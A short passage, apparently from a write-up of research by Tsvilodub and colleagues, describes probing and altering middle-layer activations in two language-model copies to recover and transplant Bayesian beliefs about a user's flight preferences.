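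Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside the models. A linear model could approximately recover the Bayesian assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences from activations in the middle layers, and it did so more accurately in the copy trained on Bayesian recommendations. Altering these activations changed that copy's recommendations somewhat, which suggests that it uses them, although no single layer accounted for the effect.

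The researchers fed each copy's recovered beliefs into the exact rule for choosing a flight. The copy trained on Bayesian recommendations chose about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the other copy's recommendations didn't use all the information in its beliefs. Transplanting beliefs from the first copy into the second improved the second's agreement with the Bayesian assistant, but not to the first copy's level. Some of the second copy's errors therefore arose after updating, when it used its beliefs to choose a flight.
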